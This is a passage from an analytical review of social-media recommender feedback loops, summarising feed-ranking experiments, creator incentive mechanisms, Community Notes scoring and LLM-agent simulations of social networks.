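In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to both the Facebook study and their own. They compared ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with ten from the chronological one for each of 806 users in February 2023. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the reader's political opponents. Readers said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations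 less than the chronological ones.

Comparing the engagement-ranked timeline with the chronological one understates how much anger ranking has added over the years if ranking has led people to write angrier tweets, because those tweets appear in both timelines. Ranking also influences which accounts people follow, and the chronological timeline is made up of those accounts' tweets.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by how much users said they wanted to see them. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents barely changed. Creators might respond to such a ranking by flattering their own side, but a test on existing tweets can't show whether they would.

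### Emergency measures during the experiment

The experiment by Guess and colleagues ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, overlapping with Facebook's emergency changes. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that these changes altered the ordinary feed, which the experiment used for comparison. Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

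Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged, the gap without them would have been about 22%:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.409}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.22$$

This is a rough illustration. The decline that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on election day, so it covered only the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days. They also counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources that had repeatedly shared false claims or, as Bagchi and colleagues describe it, had two or more reports against them. A comparison over time also can't fully separate the effect of Facebook's changes from the effect of the election on what people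 read.

In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That answers the general objection, but it left readers unaware that Facebook had changed its ranking during the experiment. The dispute is mainly about exposure to untrustworthy news. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that some of the other results might also change under normal ranking, but they did not test this.

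The episode shows how the rest of the loop can interfere with an experiment on users. Facebook's staff expected false claims about voter fraud and changed the ranking while researchers were measuring its effects. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

### Feed experiments published in 2026

In a newer and longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources.

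On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. A platform might therefore reduce hostility between parties without losing much engagement, although the effects are small and were measured only on desktop.

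Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured "equilibrium effects", because users typically take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Any such equilibrium covers only users' responses while creators carry on as before. They say that their design can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, and that creators' incentives might matter even more than the effects they measured. They expect constructive ranking to encourage constructive posts, but creators could instead learn to imitate whatever the software classifies as compassion.

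In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that earlier studies that switched the algorithm off could not show whether it had already shaped people's views. The Facebook experiment may therefore have found no change in attitudes because the change had happened years before.

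*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) compares the X experiment with a model of a chronological feed. In the model, users engage less on average but spread their engagement more evenly across the prominent accounts they already follow. If a whole platform switched to a chronological feed, the most popular creators would lose reach relative to smaller ones. Both might then change what they post, but the model does not include that response.

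### When the ranking model learns from an experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment that covers a further step in the loop, from viewers back to ranking. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign in which celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed.

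The campaign backfired, raising late-night use in the treated group by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group, even though the platform had stopped boosting the videos.

Luo and colleagues argue that the ranking model learned from the campaign. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data on their interest. The boosted video provided more. Afterwards, the platform recommended more videos in categories that celebrity fans also tend to watch, such as games, anime and sport. Time spent on live streams, which the ranking of short videos doesn't control, did not change.

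The researchers inferred this learning from recommendations and did not observe the model itself. Games gained a larger percentage of recommendations than celebrity entertainment did, and the gain for celebrity entertainment shrank after the campaign, which fits less well with this explanation. Luo and colleagues also report larger effects among people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers could not fully rule out that the celebrities also made some people fonder of the platform.

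The two groups were not completely separate either. The ranking model learns from all users, so new evidence from treated users could change what the control group saw. Popular videos could also score higher for everyone. Both effects would make the groups more alike, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds. The study shows that a brief change in exposure can outlast the rule that caused it, but it did not measure whether creators made more videos about games or celebrities as a result.

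### Why separate links don't add up to a loop

If no experiment covers the whole loop, researchers could try to combine studies of its parts. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) considers this for a loop between what people engage with, what a platform shows them and what they think. It concludes that each link probably exists in some form, but that the effects are often small and depend on the context. Studies also measure the same thing in different ways. One might define extreme content by the channel it comes from and another by its language, so the output measured for one link doesn't match the input measured for the next.

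One proposal is to run three linked experiments on the same platform with the same measures. To test whether engagement changes recommendations, for example, a browser extension could play extreme videos in the background on behalf of real users. This would avoid a weakness of bot audits, in which an automated account may behave unlike any real person.

Even with consistent measures, an estimate of the whole loop's gain can be less precise than the estimates for its links, because the gains multiply. Suppose three links have an estimated combined gain of 0.8, and each link's true gain is within 20% of its estimate. If all three true gains are 20% higher than estimated, the combined gain is 0.8 × 1.2³ = 1.38, and disturbances grow. If all three are 20% lower, it is 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.41, and disturbances die out quickly. Errors will often partly cancel, but good estimates of every link may still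 not show whether the loop settles.

### Experiments on creators, markets and time periods

To measure creators' responses, a platform has to change the rewards creators receive. It could randomly choose some creators and apply a new demotion or payment rule to them across all of their viewers. The studies of YouTube's payment thresholds made a similar comparison without random assignment. With thousands of creators, such an experiment could detect fairly small changes in the content they produce.

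Experiments that apply a new rule to only some creators can mislead because creators compete for the same audience. Suppose 100 equally popular channels share a fixed number of views, and the platform demotes half of them so that they lose 20% of their views. The other 50 channels gain those views, so the demoted channels end up with a third fewer views than the rest, although demoting all 100 would leave every channel's views unchanged. Creators in the control group may also copy whatever works for those under the new rule. Assigning whole niches, such as all baking channels, to one group or the other would reduce both problems, but there are fewer niches than channels, so the results would be less precise.

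A platform could instead randomise whole markets, such as countries or language groups. Creators, viewers and moderators in each market could then adapt to the rule together, so this is the most complete test of the loop. But markets are few and differ widely. Suppose a platform introduces a rule in ten countries and not in ten others, and changes in clickbait typically vary between countries by about 10% for unrelated reasons. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 4.5%, so an effect smaller than about 9% would be hard to distinguish from chance. English-language creators also serve many countries, and a shared ranking model can carry the effects across borders.

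Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States but not elsewhere resembles such a test. But Meta chose the country for its own reasons, so a later difference between the United States and other countries could have political causes.

Switching a rule on and off for the whole platform, in a random order, removes the competition between treated and untreated creators and exposes everyone to the full change. But people carry the effects of one period into the next. Users in the X experiment kept following the accounts they had found, and the effects of the sleep campaign lasted at least eight weeks. If each period has to last six months for creators to adjust, ten periods take five years. Creators who expect the old rule to return may also wait instead of changing their work. Regular switching could also create a cycle that researchers mistake for an oscillation produced by the feedback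 loop.

A platform could test for oscillation by making one small change and then leaving its rules alone. If creators and the ranking model tend to overshoot, their behaviour should go past its new level and then swing back, even though the platform has changed nothing else. This test can't detect oscillation caused by late enforcement, because staff are not part of the loop while they aren't allowed to change the rules. To include them, the platform would have to let them respond as usual and record what they do.

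Independent researchers can do little of this themselves. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes large platforms as "walled gardens" that have tightly restricted outside experiments. Researchers can use a browser extension to change what a volunteer sees, but not what a creator earns. They can also combine existing records. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) uses a year of YouTube watch histories and two surveys of 1,100 people in the United States to study what creators produce alongside what people watch. Without random assignment, such records can't establish which drives the other.

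### A dated log of rule changes

A public log of rule changes would be cheaper than any of these experiments. Bagchi and colleagues call for platforms to disclose major ranking changes consistently, because platforms can change the ranking during a study without telling anyone, even when researchers have registered their plans in advance. For research on the loop, each entry would need to include the date the change took effect, its size, the share of users and creators affected, and the evidence that prompted it. Meta's log of demotion rules leaves out much of this, and one entry appeared two years late.

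With accurate dates, researchers could check whether creators reacted before or after each change and how long staff took to respond to a problem. They could also add election dates, boycotts and new laws to the timeline. But the changes still wouldn't be random, because platforms act when problems peak. Creators also often hear about a rule in advance. In August 2026, for example, YouTube announced that it would double the watch time required of new applicants from February 2027, so a study that starts in February would miss anyone who rushed to qualify before then.

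Detailed entries could also help people game the ranking, because a copier who knows the exact size of a demotion can work out whether copying is still worthwhile. A platform could publish the date of each change immediately and give researchers confidential access to the other details.

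## Designs meant to steady the loop

Platforms have to choose rules before anyone has measured the whole loop. Researchers have proposed designs meant to steady it by changing what creators earn, who gets exposure, which signals ranking uses or how staff enforce rules. A few have run on live platforms, but much of the evidence comes from proofs and simulations.

### Paying creators for what they add

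Many platforms pay more for more relevant work, and their total payments don't fall when a creator's work becomes more relevant. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* that any payment rule with both properties can leave many viewers with nothing they want.

Suppose ten viewers share a platform with five creators. Six want football, and the other four want chess, gardening, jazz and sailing respectively. Each creator covers one topic, and the platform pays 1 for each viewer served, split equally among the creators who cover that viewer's topic. If all five cover football, each earns 6/5 = 1.2. A creator who switched to chess would earn only 1, so nobody switches and four viewers get nothing. In the paper's general version of this game, viewers who look only at the top item get about half the possible benefit. If they look at the top $K$ items,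 they get at most $K/(K+1)$ of the possible benefit when there are many creators.

Yao and colleagues propose a "backward rewarding mechanism", in which a creator's payment depends on her own relevance and on the creators ranked below her. In its simplest form, the creator in place $i$ out of $n$ earns

$$R_i = \sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1})$$

from each viewer. Here $\sigma_k$ is the relevance of the item in place $k$, with $\sigma_{n+1} = 0$, and the platform chooses the weights $f_1 \ge f_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Suppose three videos have relevance 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and a viewer gives full attention to the top one, half to the next and none to the last. If the weights match this attention, the payments are

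$$R_1 = 1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.35, \qquad R_2 = 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15, \qquad R_3 = 0$$

Each payment equals what the viewer would lose if that video were removed. Without the top video, for example, the viewer's benefit would fall from 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.25 to 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.90, a loss of 0.35. When a creator gains by changing her work, the total benefit to viewers minus creators' costs therefore rises by the same amount. This difference is a potential function, so under better-response dynamics, where creators take turns making changes that benefit themselves, it rises until no single creator can raise it.

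Yao and colleagues proved that every choice of weights produces a potential game. The Shapley mediator is the special case with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the football example, when all the weight is on the top item, two creators who both cover football earn nothing from it, because neither adds anything to what the other provides. Creators therefore spread out until one earns 6 from football and the others earn 1 each, and all ten viewers get what they want.

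Under this rule, creators can lose income when a lower-ranked video improves, and they may resent it. If the third video's relevance rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its creator still earns nothing, while the other two payments drop to 0.25 and 0.05. Payments also depend on small differences between scores. If two videos score 0.90 and 0.88, an error of 0.02 could double the leader's payment or reduce it to zero. Yao and colleagues leave noisy scores and limited budgets as open problems.

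They tested the rule only in simulations, with ten creators and with viewers based on artificial data or film ratings. The rule served viewers better overall than payment by exposure or engagement, mainly because smaller groups gained. The advantage shrank when it was harder for creators to leave a favourite subject. If $\sigma$ only predicts clicks, the platform will pay creators for adding clicks.

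### Steering creators towards neglected viewers

Creators may also overlook an audience because they can't see it. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who try small changes and keep the ones that increase their reward. In one example, five creators could each serve one of five viewers perfectly. One viewer has average tastes, and the other four each differ from the average in a different direction. Two creators got stuck competing for the average viewer, and another made content that fell between the tastes of two neglected viewers and satisfied neither. When the platform halved the reward for serving the average viewer, creators shifted to serving the neglected ones.

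To do this without knowing in advance who is neglected, the platform gives each group of viewers a weight $w$ and keeps updating it according to the group's satisfaction $\pi$:

$$w_{\text{new}} \propto w\,e^{-\alpha\pi}$$

If two groups start with equal weights, have satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, their weights become 0.85 and 1.15. The platform can use these weights to adjust payments or to decide how widely to distribute new videos.

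The researchers tested the second option on Instagram Reels for three weeks. For each arm of the experiment, they paired 3% of creators with 3% of users, who saw only videos from creators in their own arm. The new rule therefore applied to the whole audience of each creator in the test arm, unlike in the feed experiments. Instagram normally considered only the most relevant 1% of new videos for each user. In the test arm, it widened this to between 5% and 90% for groups with higher weights and updated the weights daily.

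Likes per impression rose by 1.13%, impressions of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger creators, the weekly changes were −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48%, which may be the start of a slow response.

Yao and colleagues take the gains as a sign that creators made more videos for niche groups, but they give no figures on what creators made. A wider choice of new videos could have produced the same gains by itself.

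### Exploration and the number of videos

Showing people some less certain matches is called exploration. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, studied how it affects the amount creators produce. In their model, each creator's topic and quality are fixed, and she chooses only how many videos to make. With one type of viewer, creator $i$ gets a share of attention

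$$s_i = \frac{x_i\,e^{\beta w_i}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{\beta w_k}}$$

where $x_i$ is her number of videos, $w_i$ is their relevance, and a lower $\beta$ means more exploration.

Suppose two creators have relevance 0.9 and 0.5, and making a video costs 5% of what the whole audience is worth. In equilibrium, each creator makes $s(1-s)/0.05$ videos, where $s$ is the more relevant creator's share of the audience.

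| β | Share of the more relevant creator | Average relevance to viewers | Total videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 10 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.7 |

Yao and colleagues proved that, with one type of viewer, matching videos to viewers more precisely always raises viewer satisfaction but beyond some point reduces the total number of videos. When matching is precise, making another video hardly changes a creator's share of the audience, so creators make fewer. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators. They also cite a field experiment on a large video network in which popularity-based recommendations increased viewing but could reduce production.

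The researchers then looked for the best compromise, using a score that added half a point per video to viewers' total satisfaction. Tuning the amount of exploration raised this score by more than 20% compared with nearly exact matching. The best settings explored more with viewers who had broad tastes, because these viewers lose the least from an uncertain match.

That score treats every extra video as valuable. Random ranking led creators to make no effort in the clickbait game, but here it leads them to make the most videos, because each one is another chance to be recommended. With cheap AI tools, a platform that explores widely could reward mass production. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that real creators also change their topics and quality.

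### Keeping a valuable niche creator

Exploration spreads exposure without a target. A platform can instead guarantee each creator a minimum. De Pasquale and colleagues compare two kinds of guarantee in an example with three creators and three groups of users. The table shows how relevant each creator is to each group:

| Group | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
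| B | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each user gets one recommendation, and creators who get less than 10% of recommendations are likely to leave. Matching everyone by relevance gives 95% of recommendations to Creator 1, 5% to Creator 2 and none to Creator 3. Creators 2 and 3 then almost certainly leave, and Group C's satisfaction falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

If the platform guarantees every creator 12% of recommendations, Creator 2 will probably stay, but so will Creator 3, whose work hardly anyone wants. With these numbers, the guarantee lowers users' immediate satisfaction by 16%, and three-quarters of that loss comes from recommending Creator 3's work.

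The alternative sets the minimum in proportion to demand. If $N_i$ is the number of recommendations creator $i$ receives, $n_u$ the size of group $u$ and $r_{u,i}$ the creator's relevance to it, the rule is

$$\frac{N_i}{\sum_u n_u\,r_{u,i}} \ge \varepsilon$$

The denominator is 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3. A minimum that gives Creator 2 the same 12%, or about 25 recommendations, gives Creator 3 less than half a recommendation. The loss falls to about 4%, and Creator 3 leaves.

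This works only if the platform can estimate relevance, which is hardest for creators few people have seen. De Pasquale and colleagues also point out that an unpopular creator may be the only one representing a viewpoint, or may improve with practice.

The platform can treat the minimum as a target for the week, rather than meeting it at every moment, and add a bonus to a creator's score in proportion to how far she has fallen behind. Suppose a creator should have 6% of the week's exposure by Thursday but has 4%. With a gain parameter of 10, her videos get a bonus of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so one with relevance 0.7 is ranked as if its relevance were 0.9. A sports creator might catch up without any bonus at the weekend, when more sports fans are online.

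### Ranking on agreement

A platform can also change the signal its ranking learns from. One option is to ask people what they want to see. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets using these answers, the timeline became less angry, but hostility towards opponents barely changed. Another is to look for agreement among people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The ratings determine which notes X displays, not how it ranks the posts.

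Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main scoring formula. Each rating has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a general average and $i_u$ is the rater's generosity. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system infers from past ratings, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. To appear, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

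Suppose raters on the left have $f_u = -1$, those on the right have $f_u = 1$, and both give 0.4 to a typical note. Note A gets an average of 1.0 from 90 people on the left and 0.2 from 10 on the right. Note B gets an average of 0.85 from both sides. A has the higher simple average, 0.92 against 0.85. But the formula attributes most of A's support to viewpoint, so A's $i_n$ is only 0.2, while B's is 0.45.

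That calculation ignores a penalty that pulls scores towards zero when ratings are few. The penalty works like adding about nine ratings of no helpfulness, so a note with $k$ ratings has

$$i_n \approx \bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average score before the penalty. A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte estimates that a third of the unpublished notes that pass the other main checks have a high enough average but too few ratings. Many never get enough. Among the older notes in this position, 69% received no ratings from established raters after their first three days.

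### Effects on posts and on their authors

Neither X nor Meta, which uses a version of X's Community Notes, automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). A note therefore affects ranking only if it changes how people engage with the post.

Community notes reduce engagement with false posts and how far they spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X in 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each post with a visible note to a weighted combination of posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared.

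| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The lifetime effect is much smaller because notes come late. The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of reposts happened before the note appeared.

Post authors also respond to notes. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compares posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40. A visible note raised the author's odds of deleting the post by 103%. If 5% of authors would delete such posts without a note, about 10% would do so with one.

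A user who deletes one post may go on posting as before. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. Users posted about as often as before, with an estimated change of −0.1% and a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. There was also no significant overall change in misleading posts, as classified by a GPT model. The quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were most misleading posted 10.2% more after a note, and there was weaker evidence that they also produced more misleading posts.

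Deleting a comment on Facebook made its author less likely to break the rules again. Deletion removes the comment's audience, whereas a community note leaves the post up and may help the account. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a study in which accounts gained followers and engagement after a note. The evidence so far suggests that notes limit the spread of individual posts but don't reduce the incentive to write misleading ones.

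### The price of waiting for agreement

In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024), notes appeared an average of 15.5 hours after the post, but half of all retweets came within the first 5 hours. Laprevotte cites a more recent average of 26 hours and says that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes. Citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, Laprevotte says that Meta publishes 6% and that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

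Lowering the threshold for showing a note would make notes appear sooner, but waiting for more ratings also helps protect against manipulation. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that a coordinated group can defeat the core formula by fabricating agreement between opposing sides. X has deployed defences motivated by the paper's estimate of how much effort this requires. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), bad raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were, could block the helpful notes they targeted.

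Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. Further checks guard against publishing notes that a single hostile rating could overturn. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the method added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. Notes that both systems published appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed method. The extra notes were slightly worse. Randomly selected raters marked them helpful in 86% of ratings, compared with 91% for the notes X had published.

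Under the new rule, one hostile account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

### Timing the penalties

The earlier model of late enforcement suggests that staff should make smaller corrections when their information is old, although creators can then benefit from gaming the system for longer. Shortening the delay would let staff make larger corrections without causing a permanent cycle. Community Notes provides evidence that acting sooner limits a post's spread, but not that it prevents oscillation. It also illustrates that faster decisions rest on less evidence.

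Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a penalty would make it switch on and off less often. Suppose copied videos make up 25% of a channel's output, and the share rises by five percentage points a month without a penalty and falls by five with one. With a single threshold of 25%, the penalty changes at every monthly review. If staff impose it at 30% and lift it at 20%, the penalty changes every two months, but the share of copied videos swings twice as far. Under YouTube's rules for Shorts from February 2027, new applicants will need twice as many views as existing partners need to keep earning. This gap is similar, but YouTube did not present it as a way to prevent oscillation.

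Advance notice gives creators time to adjust before a rule takes effect, so fewer of them have to change everything at once. It also lets them rush to qualify under the old rule, as some YouTube channels can before February 2027. Platform staff would need to count changes that creators make after the announcement, or they might tighten a rule that is already working.

The case for smaller steps and separate thresholds rests only on control theory, as does the claim that shorter delays reduce oscillation. The evidence is better for telling creators why they were penalised. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which explaining removals reduced later violations, and a study in which temporary bans led people to post more, and worse, material afterwards.

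### Six popular fixes in a simulated network

It is easier to test several links of the loop together in a simulation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small social network of 500 users, each simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini with a biography based on a US election survey. Users could post about the news, repost and follow one another. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed and half from popular posts by others.

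The network soon resembled common complaints about real ones. About 92% of follows stayed within the same political group, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers. The researchers then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to accept:

| Change | Main benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Showing other users' posts in chronological order | Much more equal attention | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
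| Showing fewer heavily reposted posts | Somewhat more equal attention | No measurable effect on partisanship |
| Showing more posts from political opponents | Almost none | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
| Favouring empathy and reasoning | Smaller advantage for partisan users; within-group follows fell to about 87% | Slightly less equal attention |
| Hiding repost and follower counts | Little | Users followed and reposted more |
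| Hiding biographies | Little | Slightly less equal attention |

The chronological feed reduced the highest follower count from 203 to 56 because popular posts no longer gained extra exposure. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts then stood out more against a neutral background.

They conclude that these problems may come from the way reposting builds networks, since the problems appeared without a complex recommendation algorithm. That conclusion is too strong, because the basic version already used a simple form of engagement ranking, filling half of each timeline with popular posts.

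Language models may also be poor substitutes for people. Larooij and Törnberg warn that their simulated users are black boxes with built-in social biases, and that such simulations are hard to calibrate against real data. A model that has learned stereotypes of Republicans and Democrats might portray the two groups as more divided than they are. Repeating the basic simulation with two other language models gave similar patterns, but those models may share the same biases.

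The result for hidden counts also seems to conflict with the Music Lab experiments, in which showing people download counts made songs' popularity more unequal. The tests differ, though, because the simulated network kept promoting popular posts after it hid the counts. The simulated users also have no income to protect, so the simulation is a better guide to how networks form than to how professional creators respond to a new rule.

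A newer simulation performed better when researchers compared its results with those from real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X and tested three ways of promoting verified news. Moving news higher in the feed increased engagement with it most. Another method, adding news posts to the feed, had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study with human participants, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This match supports using simulated users to choose which short-term changes to test on people first, but it doesn't validate the result for moving news higher or predictions about how creators would adapt over months.
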